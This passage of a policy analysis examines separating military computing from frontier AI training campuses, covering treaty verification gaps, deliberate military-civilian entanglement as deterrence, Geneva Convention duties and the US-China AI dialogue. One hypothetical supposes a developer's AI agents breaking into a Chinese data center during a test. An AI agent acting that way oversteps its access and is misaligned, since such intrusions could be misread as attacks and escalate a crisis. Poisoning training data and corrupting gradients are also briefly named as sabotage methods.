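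Declaring a facility doesn't guarantee that inspectors can visit it, either. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, but Israel's attack began on the day inspectors had planned to visit. Diario de Pernambuco reports that by November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. A war could also interrupt a count of military accelerators, when rivals would most want the result.

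No facility is fully exempt under the draft. Military and intelligence sites above the threshold would have to be registered, though Article VII allows lighter checks there, with more automated equipment and less access for foreign inspectors. If those checks couldn't show that the chips weren't doing forbidden work, the state would have to switch the chips off. Armed forces would resist that rule more than any other in the draft, and Scher and colleagues recognize that militaries may want no monitoring at all. But a full exemption would let a state move chips from inspected sites to closed ones whenever it wished.

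Even a cooperative state's chip register would have gaps. If a state had two campuses the size of New Carlisle and its register missed 1 percent of its chips, the equivalent of about 14,000 H100s would be unaccounted for. In 100 days, those chips could do more than twice the computing used to train GPT-4.

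## Mixing military and civilian computing to deter attack

A state that declares an exempt facility has agreed to keep military computing apart from AI training. It could instead mix the two on purpose. A rival may leave a training site alone if bombing it would also hit a command post, a hospital's records or the servers of the rival's own companies.

Entanglement is deliberate when a state creates or keeps an overlap between military and civilian computing because it expects the overlap to make rivals hesitate to attack. Most entanglement has more ordinary causes, such as cheap land or an existing contract. An agency that rents space in a commercial data center to save money would probably accept an equally good building elsewhere at the same price, while a government that wanted the overlap as a deterrent would refuse.

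In Northern Virginia, military and civilian computing appear to be entangled for convenience. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, counts more than 300 data centers in three counties, a short drive from the Pentagon and CIA headquarters. Good internet connections and the nearby federal government, a very large customer, are enough to explain why companies built there. An attack on the area would alarm US leaders whatever the reason for the overlap.

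### Forms of deliberate mixing

A state could try to deter attacks on its AI sites by building them near cities, where a stray missile, or a fire from a direct hit, might kill residents. However, Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports that commercial developers plan to build 67 percent of new US facilities in rural areas, where energy is cheaper.

A state could also put military systems inside the training site. NATO did something similar when it placed nuclear weapons among its infantry in West Germany. A server that relays nuclear orders would probably deter a rival most, while one that runs an army's payroll would hardly matter.

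An AI data center could also host essential civilian services. If hospitals, banks and water companies run their software in the same building, destroying the building harms people who have nothing to do with AI. Cloud companies already mix customers in this way for commercial reasons.

Finally, a state could deter attack by giving foreigners a stake in the campus. A powerful ally might own it and want to defend it, or the likely attacker's companies might rent chips there and lose their work in a strike. Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, has some of both kinds of stake, since US, Chinese and other foreign firms have invested heavily in data centers there.

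### What the attacker has to know and want

Any of these arrangements deters an attack only if:

1. The attacker knows that the site holds, or stands beside, something other than AI training.
2. The attacker values what it would destroy, or fears the response.
3. The attacker can't stop the training and spare the rest.

A rival can easily tell whether a data center is near a city or has a foreign owner, but not whether it has a military tenant. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a legal expert quoted by The Intercept, says that cloud infrastructure is often opaque "even to providers themselves". A command post can't deter an attack unless the rival knows about it, so the government would have to announce it and the rival would have to believe the announcement. But a government with no command post in the building could just as easily make the same claim. Letting the rival's officers inspect the site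 would settle the matter, but few armed forces would allow them into a nuclear command room.

Attackers differ in how much they care about disrupting civilian services. Iran struck Amazon data centers in March 2026 even though banks and payment companies used them. The Modern War Institute thinks these customers made the data centers more appealing targets, because a single strike punished both an American company and the local organizations that relied on it.

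The third condition is hard to meet, because sabotage can be far more selective than a bomb.

### When a military tenant deters

A military tenant makes an attack riskier, but it also gives the attacker something else worth destroying. Leaving aside other costs, an attack pays when:

value of stopping the run + value of destroying the tenant > chance of escalation × cost of escalation

The earlier case for separation used invented numbers in which a wider war would mean a loss of 1,000 units for the rival. With the same numbers, the rival's expected loss from an attack is 10 units without a military tenant and 50 with one.

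| Value to the rival of destroying the tenant | Harm from the run that would justify an attack | Effect of the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | more than 50 | Deters |
| 20 | more than 30 | Deters somewhat |
| 40 | more than 10 | None |
| 60 | none needed | Attracts an attack |

The tenant adds 40 units to the rival's expected loss from an attack, so it deters only if destroying the tenant is worth less than 40 to the rival. In the last row, the rival would attack the building even if the training run had already finished.

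The same military tenant can deter an attack in peacetime and attract one in wartime. Suppose the two states are already fighting, and hitting the tenant raises the chance of further escalation only from 1 to 2 percent. If that adds 10 units to the attacker's expected losses, but destroying the tenant is worth 20 because the defender's army needs it that week, the tenant's presence makes an attack more likely. Planning software for a conventional campaign fits this pattern. Nuclear command is different because the fear of escalation remains large even in a war, which makes nuclear command the most effective tenant to use as a shield, but also the most dangerous.

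### The best case for mixing

Few other defenses are available. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Mixing military and civilian computing is much cheaper and needs no treaty or inspectors.

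The theoretical support comes from Joseph Nye, a political scientist who listed entanglement as a way to deter cyberattacks, alongside the threat of punishment, good defenses and international norms. By entanglement he meant interdependence, in which a successful attack would also seriously hurt the attacker. This can restrain a state even if it fears no retaliation and expects no resistance. It also works when the victim can't tell who attacked, so it would be useful against covert sabotage.

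Nye gave an example from 2009, when China's army wanted the government to sell some of its huge holdings of dollars to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out that the sale would be very expensive for China, and the government sided with the bank.

Of the forms of mixing, only a foreign stake fits Nye's idea of interdependence well, and only if the stake belongs to the state that might attack or to somebody that state needs. Destroying a command post harms the attacker only if the victim hits back, so its presence deters through the threat of punishment. Destroying a hospital's records harms the attacker only if it cares about the patients or its own reputation.

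Even then, a rival can protect its investment by using means other than a direct attack. Modern War Institute finds a direct Chinese attack on Malaysia difficult to imagine, but suggests that Beijing could use diplomatic pressure to deny American firms access to data centers there. Chinese companies' servers would keep running. A rival could also move its companies' work out before an attack, though a sudden departure might warn the host. Some states also have little to lose. Nye thought that interdependence would do little to restrain North Korea because it has few links to the world economy.

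A country may hope that hosting a foreign-owned AI campus will lead a foreign power to protect it. The idea resembles Taiwan's "silicon shield", the claim that the world's need for Taiwanese chips discourages China from invading and gives the United States a reason to help. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that if training clusters that are slow to replace become concentrated abroad, the United States could take on "additional U.S. security commitments to defend those assets".

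Brookings considers these commitments a risk for the United States, but they may be part of the reason the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia agreed in 2025 to host American AI campuses. The host would also gain influence over the United States, because it could threaten to restrict access to the campus during a dispute. The United States should be more cautious about building campuses that give their hosts more protection.

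American ownership did not stop Iran from striking Amazon's sites in two countries that host US bases. A month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. These attacks are good evidence against the general claim that American-owned data centers are safe, but they don't test the strongest version of that claim. The United States was already at war with Iran, so Iran had less reason to worry about drawing it in. The sites also served regional cloud customers and had no frontier training cluster that would take years to replace.

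A data center campus can even give another country a reason to invade. Modern War Institute notes that companies are building data centers in southern Taiwan, away from Taipei, and suggests that China might want to seize them. An invader with that aim would avoid bombing the buildings, but their owners would still lose them if the invasion succeeded.

### Fewer attacks, more dangerous ones

Mixing can deter attacks and still make a wider war more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a training site has a 10 percent chance of being attacked and that an attack has a 1 percent chance of starting a wider war. The overall risk of a wider war is 0.1 percent. Now suppose the government installs nuclear command equipment at the site, which cuts the chance of an attack to 3 percent but raises the chance that an attack starts a wider war to 20 percent. The overall risk rises to 0.6 percent.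 To keep it at 0.1 percent, the equipment would have to reduce the chance of an attack to 0.5 percent.

Deterrence also can't prevent mistakes, such as a drone hitting the wrong building or a hacker not knowing which servers belong to the army. James Acton's work on nuclear command suggests how leaders could then mistake limited damage for the start of a larger attack. Mixing military and civilian computing makes that error easier to make, because an attacker who wanted only to stop the training run can't show that this was the aim. Even ordinary spying becomes more alarming. A developer that finds an intruder in its training cluster would normally call its security team and perhaps the police, but if the next hall relays nuclear orders, someone may have to alert the president immediately.

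Civilians bear much of the risk, usually without knowing it. Zhou (2026) explains in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* that computer systems are so interconnected that damage to one can spread to other sectors and across borders. A hospital whose records are stored in the same data center as a training run may be in another country and may never have heard of the AI developer.

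The most practical objection is that a rival can often stop a training run without harming whatever is located alongside it. The table applies this objection to the escalation ladder in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and its answers are judgments.

| Step on the ladder | Would mixing discourage it? |
|---|---|
| Spying on the developer | No, because nothing breaks |
| Secretly corrupting the training run | Hardly, because the damage can stay inside the developer's own systems |
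| Cyberattack on cooling or power | Partly, because the neighbors lose service too |
| Missile or drone strike | Yes, if the attacker cares about the neighbors or fears the response |
| Threats against unrelated targets | No, because those targets are somewhere else |

Hendrycks and colleagues compare secret sabotage to Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment program. For AI, they suggest poisoning the training data or corrupting the gradients (the corrections that chips exchange after each step), neither of which would be noticed by a bank using computers in the same building.

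If mixing pushes rivals from missiles toward hacking, it protects the building and the people near it, but not the training run. Supporters could fairly call that a success, but a government that adopted the policy to keep its AI project going would have taken on the extra danger for very little benefit.

### Near cities or far away

Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to build large AI data centers in remote places. They call this "city avoidance" and compare it to the way the nuclear powers put missile silos and command facilities far from large populations. If a rival attacked, no city would be in the crossfire.

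The comparison is imperfect, since the Pentagon stands just across the river from Washington. Still, the advice fits the rest of their theory. They recall that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable, and MAIM likewise depends on rivals being able to threaten a dangerous AI project. Surrounding a training site with apartment blocks would weaken that threat in much the same way as fortifying it.

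The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues doesn't require data centers to be in remote places, because many are already near cities and shutting one down would probably do little harm to people nearby.

These positions differ mainly in their assumptions about how a data center would be stopped. If the host government cuts the power, the neighbors are in little danger, so the data center could just as well be in a city. If the government refuses and another state has to use force, the danger to neighbors matters a great deal. The draft treaty anticipates that parties may need to disable the chips of a state that keeps violating it, so its claim that harm would be limited seems optimistic for a site that the state is willing to defend.

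A compromise looks possible. A data center holds no warheads, so a few kilometers of empty land would protect most neighbors from a conventional missile strike. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each site within 12 hours of leaving an airport with scheduled international flights. That would rule out the most isolated deserts but leave plenty of farmland.

The draft is clearer about mixing inside a building. Under it, states should avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, so that monitoring is easier. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which forbade either country from keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of keeping AI data centers apart from other computing as high, within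 one to two years. A state that deliberately mixed AI chips with other computers would therefore lose much of the benefit of inspection.

### The duties of the defender

The laws of war restrict defenders as well as attackers, although lawyers have paid much less attention to the defender's side, according to *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* (2017). Article 58 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions gives a state at war three duties, each "to the maximum extent feasible":

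- It must try to move civilians and civilian objects under its control away from military objectives.
- It must avoid putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas.
- It must take other necessary precautions to protect civilians from the dangers of military operations.

An ordinary commercial training site near a city doesn't break these rules, because it isn't a military objective. Installing a command post there could make at least part of the site a military objective, located among civilian servers and perhaps civilian homes. What counts as "feasible" is open to argument. A small country with one suitable data center could reasonably say that it had no alternative, but a government couldn't reasonably say this if it had another site and chose to mix military and civilian computing to deter attack.

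Article 51(7) of the same treaty, the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, bans states from using the presence or movement of civilians to shield military objectives from attack. Putting a military AI center under an apartment block for that purpose would clearly violate this ban. Hosting a bank's software alongside the military AI is less clearly a violation, because the rule protects people, not servers. The ban also doesn't obviously cover the reverse case, in which a command post shields a civilian training run. Article 58 is a better basis for objecting to that arrangement.

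The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, regards both sets of rules as customary law. Customary law also binds states outside the protocol, such as the United States, Israel and Iran. Governments don't accept all of the ICRC's conclusions about which rules are customary.

An attacker still has its own legal duties when the defender violates the law. ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) says that an attacker must consider all reasonably foreseeable effects on civilians, including indirect ones such as the failure of a service they rely on. The attacker must call off an attack if it expects that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Civilian neighbors can therefore give a military site some legal protection, but only from a state that obeys the law,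 so mixing works best against the most scrupulous rivals.

The ICRC also asks governments to separate the infrastructure, services and products used in military operations from civilian ones, "physically or technically", as far as feasible. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the ICRC urged technology companies to "prevent or minimize" military use of their civilian services and to tell employees about the risks.

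The ICRC's advice supports the proposal to separate military computing from AI training, but its aim is to protect civilians, and it doesn't depend on any theory about nuclear escalation. The advice may be too loose for arms controllers, because a "technical" separation could be a software partition inside one building, and a missile would destroy the computing on both sides of it.

Article 58 refers to parties to a conflict, but states cannot move a data center in the first week of a war. Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, says states should prepare in peacetime by separating military components and by clarifying when military use makes civilian infrastructure a target. She adds that not every military use makes it a target, although military use may make an attack more likely. In April 2026, Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC published a draft document on these questions,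 which they hoped to finish by the end of the year.

### Telling intent from convenience

A state's reason for mixing military and civilian computing matters legally, especially for the ban on human shields. It also matters to a rival trying to judge what the state would do in a crisis. The location of the servers is poor evidence of that reason, because a state might put a military server in a city data center either to shield it from attack or to save money.

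Internal documents would be much better evidence of officials' motives. Budget papers and old studies show that the Pentagon kept nuclear and conventional communications on the same satellites largely to save money. Similar papers for a data center might record that officials preferred one site to others because a rival would be afraid to attack it. Foreign governments would rarely see such papers in time, if at all.

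Publicity is an easier clue to observe, because mixing military and civilian computing deters only rivals who know about it. If a government told its rivals that an AI campus also supports nuclear command, with no legal or commercial need to disclose it, deterrence would be the most likely reason. The Pentagon does nearly the opposite and keeps its cloud suppliers' work secret. Balents also describes the Pentagon's next cloud contract as a way to spread AI over many places instead of concentrating it in a few fixed facilities. None of this suggests that the United States is using its commercial data centers as shields, though it could start.

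Spending can also reveal a purpose. A government that paid extra to put a training site near a city, while most developers were choosing cheaper rural land, would need to explain why. It might have a good reason, such as a spare power station or a university whose engineers it wanted to hire. Timing can be stronger evidence. If a command unit left adequate offices to move into a campus shortly after a rival threatened the training run there, an innocent explanation would be hard to believe.

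Motives can also change after a data center is built, as may have happened with China's mixed missile units. A military office could move into a commercial data center because the rent was low, and years later a defense minister could refuse to move it because rivals had become nervous about the building. A rival could test for this by offering to separate its own systems at the same time and share the cost. A government that had mixed its systems for convenience would probably argue about the price, while one that wanted to deter attack would have to find another reason to refuse.

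## What separation would cost, and more limited arrangements

Full separation would move military customers out of shared commercial sites into their own buildings, whose locations the state would declare. Armed forces, cloud companies and governments would each lose something, which helps explain why more limited arrangements may be easier to get.

### What each party gives up

An armed force would lose access to spare commercial chips. If its workload suddenly tripled, it would have only the machines already at its dedicated site, whereas a cloud customer could rent more.

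The hardware at a closed military site would also age. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, accelerators bought four years before a crisis will use about six and a half times as much electricity per operation as new ones. A hyperscaler can give its newest chips to the customers who need them and move old ones to less demanding customers, but a closed military site has nobody to pass its old chips to.

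Dispersal may be the hardest thing for a military to give up. If its computing is spread evenly over 50 commercial sites, it loses 2 percent of its capacity when one is destroyed. With five dedicated sites, it loses 20 percent, and the enemy knows which sites to target.

Companies would mainly lose the ability to share spare machines among customers. Hospitals, retailers and armies seldom all need extra machines on the same day, so they can share one reserve. Separate sites need separate reserves, and often separate engineers. Amazon is prepared to spend up to $50 billion on government cloud regions, which suggests that the largest companies can afford this. A smaller firm might stop selling to the armed forces. By one count, the Pentagon had obligated only $1 billion under its main cloud contract by 2026, a ninth of what Epoch AI estimates Google's Omaha site cost to build.

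Governments would have to reveal where their military computing is, and they couldn't take the information back if the agreement collapsed. Declaring only the civilian training sites would avoid most of this. But it is hard to persuade a government that believes it is ahead to accept even limited openness. At his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

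### The price of idle chips

Amazon's plan gives a rough price for dedicated government computing:

$50 billion ÷ 1,300 megawatts ≈ $38 million per megawatt

Omaha works out at about the same cost per megawatt, at $9 billion for 237 megawatts. The comparison is crude, because Amazon's figure is an upper limit, covers both classified and unclassified regions, and may be based on a different measure of power. Still, it gives no sign that the buildings and chips cost much more for government use, and the larger expense is probably leaving them unused.

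Suppose an armed force keeps 10,000 H100s at a classified site for five years. They draw about 12 megawatts, so the site costs roughly $460 million. In normal times the military needs 2,000 of the chips. It needs all 10,000 only once, during a war of 38 days, as long as the US campaign against Iran. The share of the site's capacity that it uses is:

(2,000 × 1,788 days + 10,000 × 38 days) ÷ (10,000 × 1,826 days) ≈ 22 percent

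Each day that a chip works then costs about $117 in construction and equipment, compared with about $32 in a shared data center that kept its chips busy 80 percent of the time. The 8,000 reserve chips account for nearly $370 million and work for 38 days. Renting the same number of chips for those 38 days at $32 a day would cost just under $10 million, and renting would still be far cheaper at ten times that price.

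The demand figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out electricity, guards and staff with security clearances. Newer chips would do the same work for less money, but the same share of the site would sit idle.

A rival that can't enter an exempt site also can't tell an idle war reserve from equipment for a secret training run. Running at 40 percent of peak speed for 100 days, the 8,000 spare chips could perform about 2.8 × 10^25 operations, more than Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-4. If the military keeps fewer chips to reassure the rival, it will need to use someone else's when a war starts.

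### Borrowing commercial chips in a war

In an April 2026 opinion article, *The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip crisis*, Katherine Carroll proposed that the military borrow commercial AI chips. Carroll is a US Space Force major and a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She worries that a military may have to retrain its AI systems quickly as a war changes, which can take thousands of GPUs. A program called Stratus is already installing GPUs inside classified facilities, but Carroll thinks stockpiling chips there would waste money between crises, compete with commercial buyers and perhaps still not provide enough for a war with China.

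She would let the military run classified work temporarily in commercial data centers, under emergency conditions defined in advance. Software would separate this work from other customers' work, as Google Cloud already does for sensitive but unclassified government data. She cites as a precedent the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which lets the military call on commercial aircraft without owning them. Industry spent an estimated $320 billion on AI hardware in 2025, and current rules bar classified work from nearly all of it.

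Carroll concedes that software controls can fail and notes that foreign nationals may work in commercial data centers. Her proposal is one officer's opinion, not US policy. But the figures support it, and a defense ministry that has just been told to leave shared sites will find it attractive.

A plan to use commercial sites for military work in wartime would also undermine a promise of separation. An inspector could truthfully certify that a site did no military work, and the site could be retraining a targeting model the day after war broke out. A rival that knew of the plan would discount every peacetime inspection, because it would care most about how the site would be used during the war.

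Some lawyers think such a contract can make equipment a lawful target even before any military use begins, and an enemy could make that argument about every data center in the reserve.

Retraining a large model needs many closely linked chips, which are most plentiful at frontier training campuses. The military would therefore have reason to use the sites that separation is supposed to keep civilian. Carroll wants software that leaves nothing sensitive behind once the work is done. This is good security, but it might also erase the evidence an inspector would need to confirm that the military had left.

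A narrower version could avoid some of these problems. The 8,000 chips in the example are about 1 percent of New Carlisle's capacity, and a government could rent that many at sites that only serve models. The reserve contracts could exclude named training campuses. A government losing a war might still seize those campuses, but it would be breaking a promise rather than carrying out a published plan.

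### Why the United States and China would pay differently

The same rule may burden the two countries very differently. Suppose, hypothetically, that one state has 10 million H100-equivalents and the other has 2 million, and that each sets aside 100,000 for its armed forces. The first gives up 1 percent of its AI computing and the second gives up 5 percent. If the agreement instead allowed each state to set aside 1 percent, the first could keep 100,000 military accelerators and the second only 20,000, which the weaker side seems very unlikely to accept.

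China is probably the state with fewer good chips. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under license, and that they were ordering few of them while they built their own. He thought they were "probably many years behind", but he was defending his government's export policy, so his estimate deserves some caution. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on November 16 the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese firms rent. Chinese companies that can't rent abroad need machines at home, so China gives up more with each accelerator it reserves for the army.

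Separation would disrupt business more in the United States than in China, because several of the Pentagon's suppliers also train frontier models. US classified networks already use dedicated equipment, so separation would mainly affect unclassified work and any government data hall that shares a campus with a training run. It is uncertain how much Chinese military work runs on commercial machines, so nobody can say with confidence that China would have less work to move.

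China may lose more secrecy than the United States by declaring its sites, because outsiders can already find and measure American data centers more easily than Chinese ones. Chinese negotiators would therefore have reason to ask for something in return, such as access to the chips that Washington has been restricting.

### Smaller steps

Governments could take several steps without separating everything. The ratings in this table are judgments, and costs would vary from country to country.

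| Measure | Cost | Can a rival check it? | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep nuclear command and early warning out of frontier training campuses | Low, if those systems haven't moved in | Hardly; a few racks are enough | Sabotage of a training run that looks like preparation for nuclear attack |
| Declare some sites civilian | Low to moderate; the state gives up military use of those sites | Poorly without inspections | Attacks based on a mistaken suspicion of military use |
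| Build new training sites apart from military tenants | Low for new sites, high for existing ones | Partly; distance is visible, tenants are not | A bomb or fire that hits both |
| Assign workloads to particular countries | Moderate; less choice of cheap land and power | Partly, through company records | Attacks on sites abroad, or pressure from their hosts |
| Set up notification and crisis channels | Very low | There is little to check beyond whether somebody answers | Accidents and intrusions that leaders misread |

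Keeping nuclear command and early-warning systems away from training campuses offers the most safety for the money, because losing them is the most likely way for limited sabotage to lead to nuclear war. This separation could help even if no rival believed it had been done, because a country whose training campus was sabotaged would still know that its warning systems were intact.

The rule would need a careful definition, because US policy is to connect nuclear command to other systems. Fujimoto and Benz describe the Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy, which aims to link information from every part of the armed forces and use AI to help commanders interpret it. One of its five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same plan. This makes it harder to list the computers on which nuclear command depends, even though it doesn't put a nuclear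 server next to a training run. A ban that covered only equipment with "nuclear" in its name could miss an ordinary data service that warning officers rely on.

**Civilian declarations.** A state could name a few training sites and promise to keep military work out of them, while saying nothing about the rest. Because it could do this alone and withdraw the promise later, the declaration would be easy to issue, but other states would have reason to doubt it.

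Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that preventing war might require credible evidence that civilian AI resources are not being militarized. He thinks confidential computing, which can check private data without exposing it, is probably good enough for commercial models. Regulators could use it now to check, for example, that a developer's training data contains no dangerous knowledge. He doesn't trust it with state secrets, because its designers didn't build it to withstand attacks by the United States or China.

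For now, a declaration could include proof about a particular data set or model, but not convincing proof that a whole site has no military customers. Even these limited proofs would offer more evidence than a public statement alone, and a state that started with them would learn which ones its rivals found persuasive.

**New sites.** Leaving a military hall out of a planned campus sacrifices little more than a convenient location. Moving a finished hall with 10,000 accelerators could cost a good part of the $460 million in the earlier example, even if the owner reused the chips, so this measure gets more expensive with every year of construction. A clause in the lease or building permit could bar military tenants, and a separate power connection would make the distance between the sites more useful. Neither would stop a company from taking on a defense customer through a reseller.

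### Which work belongs in which country

Brookings asks a related question in its August 2026 paper on American AI data centers abroad: "which assets and workloads can be located in which jurisdictions and under what conditions". It considers the choice between home and abroad too broad. The paper doesn't answer the question but sets out a nine-month research program, so answers should arrive by about May 2027. Google.org is funding the project, and Google has an interest in where it is allowed to build.

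The paper explains that companies gain from running inference near users because responses have to be fast, while training depends much less on location. A government might therefore keep frontier training and military computing at home, at separate sites, and let companies serve ordinary customers from data centers abroad. The United States already has part of such a rule, since Pentagon data must stay in the country or its territories unless an official permits otherwise.

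This is an illustration, not a Brookings proposal. The paper counts inference for research among the work that makes a site valuable for frontier development, so a rule that put "training" at home and "inference" abroad could leave an important part of a developer's research abroad, where it is more exposed.

Host governments also complicate the rule. Brookings warns that they may have legal powers to compel companies to disclose data or change their operations. The United States could promise that a data center campus in the Gulf does no work for the American military, but that promise wouldn't bind the host country's military.

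If the training moved to the United States, no host country would be involved, and an attack on the training site would be an attack on US territory. A rival would have more reason to hold back, and the United States would find an attack much harder to overlook. The paper is about protecting American assets, so its later installments may not cover how a rival would see the arrangement.

### The US-China dialogue

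The United States and China have publicly agreed on only one measure in the table, the least demanding. Fujimoto and Benz class such steps as confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through transparency and cooperation without requiring either side to accept limits. They suggest that these may be more suitable now than formal arms control, because countries are still working out what they want from AI.

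The two governments held their first AI dialogue in the United States in September 2026. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. After the summit that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News also reports that they planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. If a data center were attacked, that memorandum may matter more than the AI channel.

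The announcement left out most of the details the AI channel would need to work. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, pointed out that the White House gave no starting date and didn't explain which incidents would justify a call or what each side would share. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether a stolen model or an AI-enabled intrusion would count and "who sits at each end". In a Chinese commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 called for the November round to settle which incidents a state must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't.

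These details would determine whether the channel could help in the kind of crisis that separation is meant to prevent. Suppose that during a test, an American developer's AI agents break into a Chinese data center that also serves an intelligence agency. A call within the hour, with technical records that Chinese engineers can check, might persuade Beijing that the intrusion was an accident. A denial without evidence would persuade nobody, because a real attacker would also deny it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same Straits Times article, writes that it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

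The channel would help much less with intentional sabotage. A state that has secretly corrupted a training run is unlikely to use the channel to explain that it meant no harm to nearby military systems.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that both had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Chinese foreign ministry was more cautious, speaking of keeping AI under human control but mentioning no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

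Even a precise commitment to human control would not separate military computing from commercial AI training. A commander can personally approve every strike while the model that suggested the targets runs in the same building as a commercial training run. The September and November announcements, as press reports describe them, cover incidents, testing and human control, and don't commit either country to keeping military computing out of particular sites.

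The dialogue's next round was due on November 27, according to United Daily News. It is unclear whether it took place as planned or what it settled. Expectations beforehand were modest. Bessent hoped to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by The Straits Times, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right, any state that wants to keep its command systems away from AI training will have to start by separating the two in its own facilities.
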